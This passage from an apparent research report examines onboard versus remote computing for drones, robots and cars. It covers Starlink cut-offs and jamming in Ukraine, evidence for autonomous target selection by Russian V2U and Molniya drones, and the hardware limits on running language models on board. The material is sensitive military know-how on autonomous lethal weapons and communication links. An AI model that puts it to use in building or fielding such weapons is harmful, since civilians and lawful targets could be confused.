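In split computing, the machine runs part of a model and a server runs the rest. In September 2026, Azimi and colleagues, at universities in Klagenfurt and Vienna, tested their 256-million-parameter model entirely on a Jetson, entirely on a server, and split between the two. The model's encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a projection module condenses these lists, and a decoder uses them to write the answer. In the split version, the Jetson ran the encoder and projection module, and the server ran the decoder.

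| | All on board | Split | All on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | 2.76 s | 2.09 s | 0.72 s |
| Energy the Jetson used | 26 J | 15 J | – |
| Data sent per request | 10 KB | 376 KB | 821 KB |
| Total time at 2.1 megabits per second | 2.77 s | 3.59 s | 3.87 s |
| Total time at 43.5 megabits per second | 2.73 s | 2.19 s | 0.83 s |
| Total time at 65 megabits per second | 2.73 s | 2.17 s | 0.77 s |

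Splitting saves little time because the Jetson still needs 1.41 seconds to process the picture. It saves 42% of the energy, or 11 joules, which would keep the example quadrotor with its Orin NX in the air for only a twentieth of a second. Even with a request every three seconds, the saving is less than 2% of the drone's total power, and the measurement leaves out the radio's energy use. Memory is a better reason to split a model, since peak graphics memory use on the Jetson fell from 854 megabytes to 472.

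Where designers divide the model makes a big difference to the amount of data. The software cuts each picture into tiles, and the encoder describes every tile with 1,024 lists of 768 numbers. The projection module merges each block of 16 neighbouring lists into one and condenses it to 576 numbers, which leaves 64 lists per tile:

(1,024 × 768) ÷ (64 × 576) = 786,432 ÷ 36,864 ≈ 21

Splitting the model after the projection module therefore sends about one twenty-first as much data as splitting it straight after the encoder. For a square picture, at one byte per number, that means 0.6 megabytes instead of 13. Few designers would send 13 megabytes when they could send the photograph itself, and splitting the model sent 54% less data on average than sending a JPEG file. The reduction is larger for high-resolution photographs, some of which exceeded 20 megabytes in this test. But a drone could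 shrink those before sending them and lose little, because the model itself reduces large pictures to 2,048 pixels on the longer side.

Azimi and colleagues replayed a recording of a 4G connection to test the effect of the network. In the worst half-minute, the speed averaged 2.1 megabits per second and at times dropped to zero. Running everything on board was fastest in that interval, and running everything on the server was fastest in the two better ones. From their figures, the server becomes faster than the Jetson at about 3.2 megabits per second. Splitting the work between them becomes faster than the Jetson only at about 4.5, when the server alone is already faster, so splitting is never the quickest choice with this model and these pictures.

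The averages also don't show the most important difference, which is what happens when the connection drops to zero. The onboard version still answers in under three seconds, while the other two give no answer until the signal returns. A drone that carries only the first two stages of a model cannot finish the computation alone.

All three versions ran the same very small model, and Azimi and colleagues did not measure its accuracy. A server is attractive mainly because it can hold a model thousands of times larger, so the study shows the drawbacks of a connection better than the benefits.

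### Asking for help only when stuck

Chen and colleagues' CoDrone system splits the work among three computers. On the drone, a Jetson Nano runs a small network that takes a greyscale image and returns a steering angle and a probability of collision. A nearby server can run the same network along with a larger model that estimates distances. A large vision-language model in the cloud handles situations that the other two computers cannot resolve.

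A tiny scheduling network uses the steering angle, the current and recent collision risk, and the bandwidth to decide where to process each picture, how much to compress it and whether to use the distance model. The drone stops in mid-air and queries the cloud model if the collision risk suddenly jumps while the drone is swerving, or if the distance model finds an obstacle straight ahead twice in a row. In one simulated flight, after the drone had strayed into roadside bushes, the cloud model turned it 120 degrees to the right, moved it 2 metres sideways, turned it back 10 degrees and, after another look, returned control to the onboard network.

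CoDrone flew 40% farther on average than the systems Chen and colleagues compared it with. Part of this gain came from the distance model. Without any cloud model, CoDrone flew up to 86 metres farther on average than an earlier system that also shared work with a server. The cloud model added up to 62 metres more. When bandwidth fell, the scheduler moved work back onto the drone or compressed the images more, and the flight continued.

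The flights were simulated along one stretch of coast, and Chen and colleagues averaged results over only five flights per setting. When the version without a cloud model ran into trouble, it only hovered for a fixed time and tried again, so a simple rule such as backing away and turning might have achieved some of the same gain. Still, CoDrone shows how a drone with a very weak computer can get help from a large model without depending on it constantly.

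### Mobile and satellite links on flying drones

Chintareddy and colleagues measured a mobile network and a satellite link on drones weighing more than 5 kilograms, flown over rural land in the United States. Over Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, 95% of round trips took less than 50 milliseconds, while 80% took less than 150 milliseconds over Verizon's mobile network. Both links are usually fast enough for a remote pilot, but both percentages are well below 99.9%.

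Flying higher gave the drone a clear line of sight to the mobile towers and a much stronger signal, but it also put so many towers in range that the drone switched between them three to four times as often. The worst switch added 275 milliseconds of delay. Satellite terminals need to face the sky. In a test on the ground, tilting the Starlink terminal 60 degrees towards the south raised the delay above 800 milliseconds and almost stopped the flow of data. A drone that banks steeply could lose its link in the same way.

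*Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026) reports similar flights near Catania in Sicily. Round trips took 40 to 50 milliseconds, but every 13 seconds the delay jumped and the link occasionally lost data, probably because the terminal was changing satellites. Fast flight and sharp manoeuvres sometimes cut the data rate severely. Carrying the terminal shortened the flight by only 8%. Such interruptions could make a remote pilot crash the drone, but they would have little effect on control by a remote model that sends one order a minute.

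### When someone wants the link to fail

Nobody was trying to break the connection in those tests. The war in Ukraine tests remote links under much harsher conditions, mostly with human pilots in control. The results also apply to AI because a remote model would need the same pictures and send the same commands.

In January 2026, Russian forces hit vehicles on a highway up to 100 kilometres behind the front using Molniya drones, cheap plywood and foam aircraft that normally have a range of about 30 kilometres. They had fitted the drones with Starlink terminals, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), and conventional jamming had little effect on the connection. SpaceX was able to stop it by first imposing a speed limit and then switching off every terminal not on an approved list. DroneXL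 (2026) reports that Russian battlefield communications collapsed within hours.

Ukraine later suffered from the same dependence. On 14 October, Ukrainian drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to lose their connections above 160 kilometres per hour. *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (Meduza, 2026) reports that the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres per hour the next day and then rose again. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) cites an open-source project's count, in which recorded hits on Russian equipment on the first day were 71% below the previous month's average. One day's count is noisy, but a Ukrainian commander also said that one unit had lost more than $1 million worth of drones that night.

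Who was responsible for the limits remains disputed. Meduza cites Western media reports that the Trump administration ordered them. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that, according to President Zelensky, SpaceX denied any restrictions and blamed a technical problem. The limits eased in late October and returned in November. In *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026), military sources said on 27 November that the limits were still forcing Ukraine to cancel some missions.

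A jammer affects a much smaller area than a decision by the satellite company. The Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov estimates that each Russian Starlink jammer covers 25 square kilometres (Mukhina, 2026, *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers*). A circle of that size is 5.6 kilometres across, and a drone flying at 160 kilometres per hour would cross it in about two minutes. Losing the link for that long can ruin a remotely piloted flight, but a drone with competent piloting software on board could fly straight through. Jammers also have to transmit, which makes them easier to find. Russia now camouflages them, and Ukraine says it hit one in occupied Donetsk Oblast in November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit a Russian Starlink jammer in occupied Donetsk Oblast*).

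### Relays and cables

After the February cut-off, a Ukrainian drone commander expected Russia to need about six months to replace Starlink, according to Euromaidan Press' *SpaceX's Starlink block is already disrupting Russia's elite drone unit as predicted*. He was roughly right, as by late summer Russian jet-powered drones were hunting for targets over Kyiv using a mesh network, in which each drone's radio relays signals for the others. The chain starts at ground stations near the front or the border. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes a strike on a Kyiv business centre in which a second drone circled nearly 3 kilometres up and relayed the attacking drone's signals, despite jammers across the city. Russia has to keep enough drones in the right places for such a chain to hold. It is also building its own satellite network, Rassvet, which Ukrainian military intelligence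 says Russian forces already use to communicate, according to Flynn (2026), in *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*.

Fibre-optic drones communicate through a thin glass fibre that they unwind as they fly, so radio jamming does not affect the link. *Don't believe in fairy tales* puts the reach of Russian fibre-optic drones at up to 50 kilometres and sometimes more. Light travels 50 kilometres through glass in a quarter of a millisecond. The fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range. Within that range, fibre removes the onboard computing limit more thoroughly than any other link, because the computer at the operator's end can be as big as a truck can carry.

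Relays can also serve drones that mostly fly themselves. In June 2026 the American company Shield AI announced a test flight in Oklahoma with Hornet strike drones from the European firm Destinus. A V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that takes off vertically, relayed messages between the ground station and the Hornets. The team had uploaded mission plans before launch and sent changes during the flight, according to Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma*. When the V-BAT passed on a new target location, a Hornet's onboard software planned a low route to it that followed the terrain and took newly reported threats into account. The operator kept the decision to attack, according to Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind*. In a later test in Spain, the drone began its final dive on an operator's command (Shield AI, 2026).

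This combines planning before departure with occasional instructions. The link had to carry only targets, threats and orders, while the onboard computer handled the flying and route planning. The accounts come from companies with a product to sell and give no failure rates, so they show that the arrangement can work but not how often it does under jamming.

### What a link exposes

A connection can remove the onboard computing limit, but it also gives outsiders ways to interfere. A company that hosts a model can record every request and refuse some of them. A satellite company can tell terminals apart and cut them off selectively. Myronyshena's sources say that the Starshield limits apply only over occupied territory, so whoever enforces them must be able to tell a terminal's location as well as its speed. Users can also reveal their own locations. After the February cut-off, Ukrainian volunteers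 posing as a service for re-registering terminals tricked more than 2,425 Russians into revealing where theirs were, according to B2B News (2026).

These controls depend on an outside company owning part of the system. If an army runs an open-weight model on its own server and reaches it through its own cable or mesh network, neither a model developer nor a satellite company can log its use or switch it off. An enemy can still try to find and jam any radios.

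Jamming and cut-offs deprive drones of remote intelligence, which can make an army much less effective for a while, but they also give it a strong reason to put more autonomy on board. Kuragina concludes that Ukraine's most realistic alternative to Starshield is a mixture of communication channels and autonomous drones. Russia's Molniya drones may already show the same shift. In January people were steering them through Starlink, and by July some were attacking without radio antennas. The cut-off cannot be the only cause, since the V2U was already flying without an operator and autonomy also reduces the need for trained pilots. But defenders who rely on jamming can expect it to become less effective each year.

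For the hardware argument, the amount of data a link can carry matters more than whether a link exists. A radio too slow for pictures can still carry an order to stop or return, which takes a few dozen bytes. It can also carry an order from a frontier model to search the next valley, which is just as short, and the drone could report back in a sentence or two. Limiting bandwidth would prevent a remote model from steering the drone but not from commanding the mission, so a designer could not rely on a narrow link to let a person recall the drone while keeping a remote model from running it. The mission-level and general-agency claims are therefore safe to apply only to a drone with no usable link, which nobody can call back.

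## What military drones in the field carry and do

A drone with no usable communications link has to carry every program it needs. Investigators have taken apart some drones of this kind from the war in Ukraine. The wreckage can show which computer a drone carried and whether it had a radio, but rarely what the software did in flight. Most public accounts of that come from one of the two armies or from companies that sell drones.

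### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a small attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of about 40 to 60 kilometres. In a CSIS study of Russian drones, Kateryna Bondar reports that it carries a Jetson Orin on a Chinese carrier board made for the Orin NX and Orin Nano, so it has at most 16 gigabytes of memory. The drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, an older detector than the YOLOv7 that Miller and Lohn tested. The standard versions of YOLOv5 have about 2 to 87 million parameters, and the largest takes up about 170 megabytes at 16 bits, or 2% of an Orin Nano's memory.

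The drone appears to navigate by comparing its camera view with stored photographs of the ground, according to Ukrainian military intelligence findings in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). This kind of navigation needs very little computing. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's self-guiding weapons, notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles already matched camera images to stored scenes in the 1980s.

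CSIS concludes that the V2U searches for, identifies and selects targets by itself. People still decide where to send it, which images of the ground to load and what kinds of objects to train its detector on.

Some V2U drones had a link to a pilot. In June 2025, Ukrainian intelligence described one that carried a mobile-network modem with a Ukrainian operator's SIM card, and said a pilot could use the modem to fly the drone through its camera. CSIS reports modems in drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025, but none in those from October and November. The missing modem is the best evidence of autonomy because it doesn't depend on interpreting the software. Nobody could have steered those later drones after launch, though that alone doesn't show how they chose targets.

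The evidence that V2Us act as a group is weaker. CSIS describes a May 2025 attack in which seven of them left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so a pilot may have directed that attack. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but calls this an inference.

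Even if the seven drones did act alone, they may not have needed a planner. A short rule could produce the same behaviour, such as circling and then attacking whenever the detector finds many vehicles. People may have programmed the drones before launch to leave their route for a better target, even though this looks like mission-level autonomy from the ground.

It is also unclear how well the V2U recognises objects. CSIS describes it as relying on contrast, shape and motion rather than classifying objects, which is odd because YOLO networks are designed to classify objects. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says armoured vehicles and howitzers are easy to recognise because little else looks like them. But both armies also move soldiers in civilian vehicles, and a drone could hardly tell these from other cars unless it saw people in uniform getting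 in. The V2U's computer may therefore be good enough to attack a car but not to judge whether it is a lawful target.

### The Molniya

The Molniya shows how quickly a cheap drone can gain autonomy. According to CSIS, it began as a garage project and initially cost about $300, but better optics and a satellite link raised that to about $5,000. In the ordinary version, an operator picks a target and the software follows that patch of the image, even if the signal fails. The software cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated attack drone that costs around $50,000.

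By July 2026 some Molniyas seemed able to choose their own targets. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, the New York Times report on the attack in Zaporizhzhia, says investigators based this conclusion on the drone's Jetson module, which was not encrypted. It held images of the ground and code that, they said, showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same report, says that the drone flew in a group of about six and that none of them was transmitting. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

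The hardware evidence is unusually good because reporters photographed the modules in two drones and NVIDIA confirmed that the pictures showed a Jetson Orin. The company doesn't sell the module in Russia, but Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that it is sold there on resale markets. But neither drone was the one that killed the three civilians, and the wreckage of that one does not appear in the Times article. The description of the code comes only from Ukrainian officials and the experts working with them.

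Bondar told the Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. This seems to conflict with Bondar's own study, published four months earlier, which says Russia kept deploying the V2U despite civilian casualties. Both statements can be true if the evidence for the earlier deaths is weaker, which is a reason to give more weight to the Molniya case than to the V2U.

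Ukraine says that Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Adding a module costing a few hundred dollars and a trained detector was apparently enough to let a drone choose its own targets instead of following a person's choice, without a new airframe or a large model.

### Where the claims are larger than the evidence

The Lancet, another Russian drone, shows why a maker's description of its product deserves little weight. Its maker, ZALA Aero, has credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked as if a human was piloting the drone. A Lancet operator has described switching on a feature called "Ira" for the final approach, which would mean that a person chooses the target and the software only finishes the attack. Since the Ukrainian experts played down a Russian claim here, they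 evidently do not describe every Russian drone as autonomous.

There is much less evidence that the Shahed MS001, a larger long-range drone, operates autonomously. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone* cites a Ukrainian major general, Klochkov, who says the drone carries a Jetson Orin, a thermal camera and a radio modem, and calls it a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own. Klochkov was also complaining that Ukraine buys new defences too slowly, so a frightening description helped his argument. Unlike the later V2Us, this drone also has a radio, so a person could still be involved.

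The Orion belongs to a class of drones that typically weigh more than 600 kilograms, so it could easily carry many Jetson modules. Yet Ukrainian specialists who examined recovered Orions found no computer suited to onboard AI, and CSIS concludes that people fly the drone conventionally. In 2021 its maker, Kronshtadt, presented a concept for a jet drone that would command up to ten smaller ones, but three years later the company showed only a revised airframe. A drone's carrying capacity is therefore a poor guide to its autonomy, since some Molniyas, which are much smaller and made of plywood, carry a better AI computer than the recovered Orions did.

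### Ukraine's drones

Most Ukrainian drones automate parts of an attack and leave the choice of target to a person. In an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a reporter who spent 18 months visiting manufacturers, test ranges and frontline units describes software that often runs on microcomputers like the Raspberry Pi. Depending on the drone, the software can make it take off or hover, work out its position, fly it to the area of attack, and recognise, follow and strike a target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* adds that these systems typically do not find, select and attack a target entirely on their own.

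Even this partial autonomy gets far more drones to their targets. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) cites a CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, an army would have to launch five to ten drones for one to arrive without AI-assisted navigation, but only one or two with it. Steckler notes that the precision of the strikes remains low. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $300.

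The American company Perennial Autonomy deliberately leaves the choice of target to a person in its small quadcopter, the Bumblebee. Ukraine has received tens of thousands of the first version, a source close to the company told the defence publisher Janes (2026). The AI identifies possible targets, "which the human operator then chooses from", and the company, according to the same source, does not support fully autonomous selection or attack. The second version can hold its position while the operator tries to lock onto a target, and it controls its own speed in the final phase. A participant in a US Army evaluation told Janes that the aircraft weighs less than 9.1 kilograms and its battery about 4 kilograms. A 180-gram Orin NX would add only about 2% to the aircraft's weight, so limited lifting capacity does not explain why a person still chooses the target.

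Perennial also makes the Hornet, an attack drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres. It is unrelated to the Destinus drone of the same name that flew in Shield AI's relay test. A source quoted by Janes said most of Ukraine's strikes with the Perennial drone used AI guidance and targeting, and Janes's reference book describes the system as autonomously detecting, tracking and engaging targets. That description is hard to reconcile with the company's stated policy unless a person approves the target first. Phrases like "AI targeting" can be used with or without such approval, so they do not show whether a person or the software chose the target.

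Some Ukrainian tests have reportedly gone further. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) examines a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, about a battle near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. He says ten drones cut their communications, switched to a "Terminator mode", searched for Russian soldiers and killed some without human approval. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim, which surfaced two years after the event, and a drone developer may benefit from being seen as the first to do this.

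A statement by Mykhailo Fedorov is more credible. Meduza reported that Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, said Ukraine was testing drones in occupied Crimea that choose their own targets. This goes against Ukraine's official position that people stay involved in such decisions, so the statement had no obvious benefit for the government. But Fedorov did have a programme to defend. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) describes him as an advocate of robot warfare who expected the work to continue. No deaths from the Crimean tests were publicly known by late August.

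In October 2026 Ukrainian soldiers said that people still make the decision to attack, according to Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026). That may well be true of the drones they use every day, even if a few experimental units do something else.

### The Swedish test

In September 2026, a Swedish drone with NATO backing picked its own target and bombed it, though it relied on a map that people had drawn (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). This is very likely the drone that Downing described, which ran a small model on a Jetson Orin Nano with no outside communication. If so, the smallest module in NVIDIA's current family was enough to select and strike a target.

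People still controlled where this could happen. Enforcing a boundary on a map takes almost no computing, because the drone only has to compare its position with a list of coordinates. But the drone has to know where it is, which is harder when an enemy jams satellite navigation. A boundary also protects only the people outside it. Inside the area, safety depends on how well the detector distinguishes targets from everything else, and a successful demonstration provides very little evidence of that.

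### American aircraft and the programmes behind them

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing jet drones to fly alongside crewed fighters. Its first two prototypes are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. The limits on onboard computing are far looser on aircraft of this size than on a quadrotor. Five of NVIDIA's T5000 modules would hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, with 140 gigabytes to spare. They would draw at most 650 watts and cost about $25,000, which is little for an aircraft priced in millions. If generating each token required reading 16 gigabytes from memory and the modules worked one after another, the model could write up to about 17 tokens per second, according to the formula for writing speed.

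That calculation does not describe either aircraft. Public accounts of military jets flown by AI describe specialised piloting software, such as Shield AI's Hivemind, which has flown a modified F-16 in tests. According to Small Wars Journal, the programme builds legal and operational constraints into the aircraft from the start and aims to keep the decision to use lethal force with a person. Policy and doubts about reliability are therefore what keep a general-purpose agent from flying such a jet, and the Air Force could change its policy without changing the hardware.

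The Pentagon has also offered $100 million in a challenge to develop software that lets commanders direct drone swarms by voice. OpenAI's reported role is limited to translating commands into instructions the drones can use. This work can be done away from the drones, and one part of it, speech recognition, needs only a small model. The largest version of Whisper, whose weights OpenAI has published, has about 1.5 billion parameters and would take up 3 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

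It is easy to limit a model to translating orders when they are precise, such as an order to send drone four to a given point. An order to search a wood requires some person or program to divide the wood among the drones and decide what to do if one crashes. If the translating model made those decisions, it would be planning part of the mission. In the DroneCATS tests, small models did this kind of planning badly and only some frontier models did it well.

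The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. The target is for it to start work by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo described in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Such a command creates steady demand for autonomy, but it does not show that the technology is ready.

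So far, frontier models have had a clearer effect at headquarters than on drones, but a model used at headquarters can still influence which places drones attack. The US military processes targets with software called Maven. According to a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official cited by Steckler, image recognition raised Maven's output from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000.

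Outsiders have much less good evidence about China because its forces have not fought a recent war in which an enemy could collect and dismantle large numbers of their drones. They depend mostly on official displays and company claims. Steckler reports that China is training soldiers to deceive enemy AI, for example by corrupting its data. Chinese industry supplies many of the motors, batteries and other ordinary parts in drones on both sides. But CSIS found that Chinese companies made less than 9% of the 705 AI-related components it identified in Russian unmanned systems, while American companies made 57% of the processors.

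### Who decides what

The table separates what the software reportedly decides from what people decide. The last column matters as much as the others because most of these accounts come from people with a stake in the answer.

| System | Onboard computer | What the software decides | What people decide | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2U, late 2025 | Jetson Orin | Which target to attack | Where to send it and what to train it on | Ukrainian analysts, through CSIS |
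| Molniya, July 2026 | Jetson Orin | Which object to hit at a site | The site and the kinds of object | Ukrainian officials, through Kramer |
| Lancet | Not identified | The final approach | The target | A Russian operator, through CSIS |
| Ukrainian drones with partial autonomy | Often like a Raspberry Pi | Navigation, tracking and the final approach | Usually the target | A reporter, through the AI Incident Database |
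| Bumblebee | Not identified | Which targets to suggest, and its final speed | The target | A source close to the maker, through Janes |
| Swedish test drone | Probably Jetson Orin Nano | Which target to attack in an area | The area | Amir and Downing |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Not identified | Parts of sensing and coordination | Whether to use lethal force | Small Wars Journal |

Drones with very similar computers can leave people with very different roles. In the table, the ordinary Ukrainian drone and the Swedish one both use cheap boards, but a person usually picks the target for the Ukrainian drone and only the area for the Swedish one. The difference comes from the software and what the army permits.

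### Obstacles other than hardware

Most drones still have pilots, even though cheap computers may be enough to pick a target. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, sorts the American military's obstacles to autonomy into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. Onboard computing is only one of the technical problems.

Steckler acknowledges that the best object detectors for edge devices perform roughly 30% worse than laboratory versions, and that reasoning models take far too long on a drone for battlefield decisions. Miller and Lohn reported a similar performance gap between the large and small versions of YOLOv7 in 2023. The gap varies by task, however, because a small model can catch up more easily on a narrow task, as Wang and colleagues' weed detectors did.

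Getting good data is a separate difficulty. In 2024 the manager of a US Army project to supply AI said that the data it needed was scattered, unlabelled and in "pretty tough shape". Navigation by camera works best for aircraft flying high, because satellite images show the ground from a similar angle. There is no comparable library of images for drones flying just above the trees. Enemies also use inflatable vehicles, smoke and covers that hide heat to mislead sensors. US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

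A faster chip would not have helped that camera if its model had never been trained to recognize people in boxes. But a larger model with broader knowledge might have flagged a moving box as suspicious, so the hardware and data problems are partly linked.

Trust in military AI depends on testing. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere but that "you have to take into account that it can make mistakes". Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise its testing, with better test environments and teams that try to make systems fail, and argues that cutting testing could endanger soldiers and discourage them from using AI. Testing matters particularly for small drones, because a commander who has seen one crash into the wrong building will probably want a human pilot to fly them again.

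Procurement and habit slow adoption further. The US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test, and Steckler expects changing how it fights to be even harder. The Army first paired helicopters with drones in Iraq in 2006, and Steckler describes the two decades since as stagnation. Building autonomous drones in very large numbers would also require non-Chinese components that do not yet exist.

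These obstacles are real, but they are a weak basis for a safety argument. Steckler expects a total war against an equal opponent to lower most of them, though some technical and industrial problems would still take time to solve. Such a war would also create the greatest pressure to field untested weapons. The obstacles also restrain some armies less than others. Russia already tolerates garage-built designs and mass-produces the ones that work, and Ukrainian officials accuse it of testing autonomous drones on petrol stations in an inhabited city. An army that accepts mistakes can skip much of the testing that holds back a more careful one.

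### How far to trust these accounts

Several reports that look independent rely on the same people. CSIS used open sources and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, and its account of the V2U links to the Telegram channel of Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian adviser who estimated the reach of Russia's Starlink jammers. Meduza links to the same channel for its statement that Ukraine had found similar wreckage before July. Beskrestnov is a specialist and may be right about all of it, but articles that repeat his findings do not independently confirm them.

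In September 2026 Beskrestnov said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in AI for drones, naming the V2U and the new Molniya, and that Russian systems could recognise a soldier by the presence of a weapon. Скубей (2026), in *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»*, an article for the Russian state outlet RT, used the remark to introduce experts who praised Russia's achievements. Agreement between the two sides adds less credibility than usual here, because both have reasons to exaggerate what the drones can do. Ukraine gains from a warning that may bring help or tighter export controls, and Russia gains from looking advanced.

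Secrecy has the opposite effect, because governments hide their best systems, and states that promise human control have a reason to keep quiet about tests without it. A drone without a data link may also leave no operator logs or video after an attack, according to Small Wars Journal. Outsiders will therefore have less to check as drones become more autonomous. They can still identify a computer from a photograph and see that an antenna is missing, but they have to take someone's word for what the software was meant to do.

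The target-level claim fails even without the accounts of the software, because modules that can run a detector have been found in drones that have no means of contacting a pilot. The Swedish test adds a case outside the war. Nobody has published a count of flights, hits and mistakes for any of these drones, so it is unknown how often they attack the wrong thing.

The V2U is the only serious counterexample to the mission-level claim, but a few rules written in advance could explain what witnesses saw. A drone that worked out a sensible new plan in a situation its makers had not prepared for would be better evidence against the claim. The Hornets in the Oklahoma relay flight replanned their routes around newly reported threats, but people chose the targets and decided whether to attack.

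No public evidence shows a small drone with general agency. Because militaives keep secrets, this absence is less informative than it would be for civilian machines. However, Ukraine has recovered many Russian drones, and the AI that CSIS describes on board them is narrow. Russian developers adapt open-weight language models for military software, according to CSIS. The V2U's computer could hold a language model with a few billion parameters. If Russia loaded one, the wreckage would contain the same Jetson module as before, and investigators would learn of the change only if they could read the drone's storage.

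## What cars and robots with more power carry

Carrying the Orin NX shortened the example quadrotor's flight time by about a third. An electric car that uses 180 watt-hours per kilometre and averages 25 kilometres per hour in town draws about 4,500 watts, so the same module, at 25 watts, shortens its range by only about half a percent. Larger machines can therefore carry far more computing, but not all of them do.

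### The computers on board

All the machines below use NVIDIA computers, so they are fairly easy to compare. The car is Hyperion 10, NVIDIA's reference design for self-driving vehicles, which has two DRIVE AGX Thor computers. The memory and bandwidth figures are those of the developer kit. The car's power estimate assumes that each computer draws as much as the T5000, a robot module of the same chip generation.

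| Machine | Computer | Memory | Bandwidth | Advertised 8-bit operations per second | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | Jetson Orin NX | 16 GB | 102 GB/s | 157 trillion | 40 W |
| Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, with add-on computer | Jetson Xavier NX | up to 16 GB | 60 GB/s | 21 trillion | 20 W |
| Unitree G1, a 35-kilogram humanoid, research version | Jetson Orin NX | 16 GB | 102 GB/s | 157 trillion | 40 W |
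| Larger humanoid | Jetson T5000 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | about 1,000 trillion | 130 W |
| Self-driving car | two DRIVE AGX Thor | 2 × 64 GB | 2 × 273 GB/s | about 2,000 trillion | about 260 W |

The G1 has the same module as a small drone, and Spot's add-on computer is a generation older, although Spot can carry 14 kilograms. Walking robots can get by with little computing because balance and gait need only small, fast programs. Power still limits the G1. Its battery holds about 420 watt-hours and lasts about two hours, so the robot draws about 210 watts on average. Adding a T5000 at full power would cut battery life to about an hour and a quarter.

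### The largest model that fits

At 4 bits per parameter, each gigabyte of memory holds 2 billion parameters. The other software on Cai and colleagues' drone took up about a third of its 16 gigabytes. The table sets aside the same share on every machine, which may be too little for a car that is also processing images from a dozen cameras.

| Machine | Memory left for weights | Largest model at 4 bits | An open-weight model that fits |
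|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone, Spot or G1 | 10.7 GB | 21 billion parameters | gpt-oss-20b (20.9 billion), barely |
| Car, using one of its two computers | 42.7 GB | 85 billion | Llama 3.3 (70 billion) |
| Larger humanoid | 85.3 GB | 171 billion | gpt-oss-120b (117 billion) |

The first row makes the small machines look more capable than they are, because gpt-oss-20b as published takes up nearly 14 gigabytes. A drone maker would have to round its weights further or trim the other software to make it fit. NVIDIA lists the model as running on its Orin and Thor computers, but the Orin family includes a 64-gigabyte module, so the listing doesn't show that the model fits on the smaller ones.

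The car has less usable memory than the humanoid because its designers sized the memory for driving and may reserve the second computer as a backup. They could easily add more. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025 with a trillion parameters, would fit on five T5000 modules, which would cut the car's city range by about 13%.

Speed is less of a problem than these sizes suggest. The larger gpt-oss model is a mixture of experts that uses about 5 billion of its parameters per token, so the T5000's bandwidth allows up to about 105 tokens per second. Even at a third of that, roughly what Wu and colleagues achieved on their drone, the robot would have a short plan within seconds. The model accepts only text, so another program would have to describe the camera images. Google's Gemma 3 and other models that accept images also run on these computers. According to NVIDIA, Gemma 3 can take in 128,000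 tokens at once on a Thor, enough for a long list of instructions.

### How a driverless car uses its connection

A robotaxi's onboard computer controls its steering and braking. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, said in December 2025 that it trains very large models in data centres and distils them into smaller ones for the car. In an ambiguous situation, such as a blocked lane, the car can request help from remote staff, who may answer a question, choose a lane or propose a path but don't drive. Waymo says the onboard software does not rely solely on this advice and controls the car throughout. In 2023 the head of Cruise, a competitor that has since closed its robotaxi service, said its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time.

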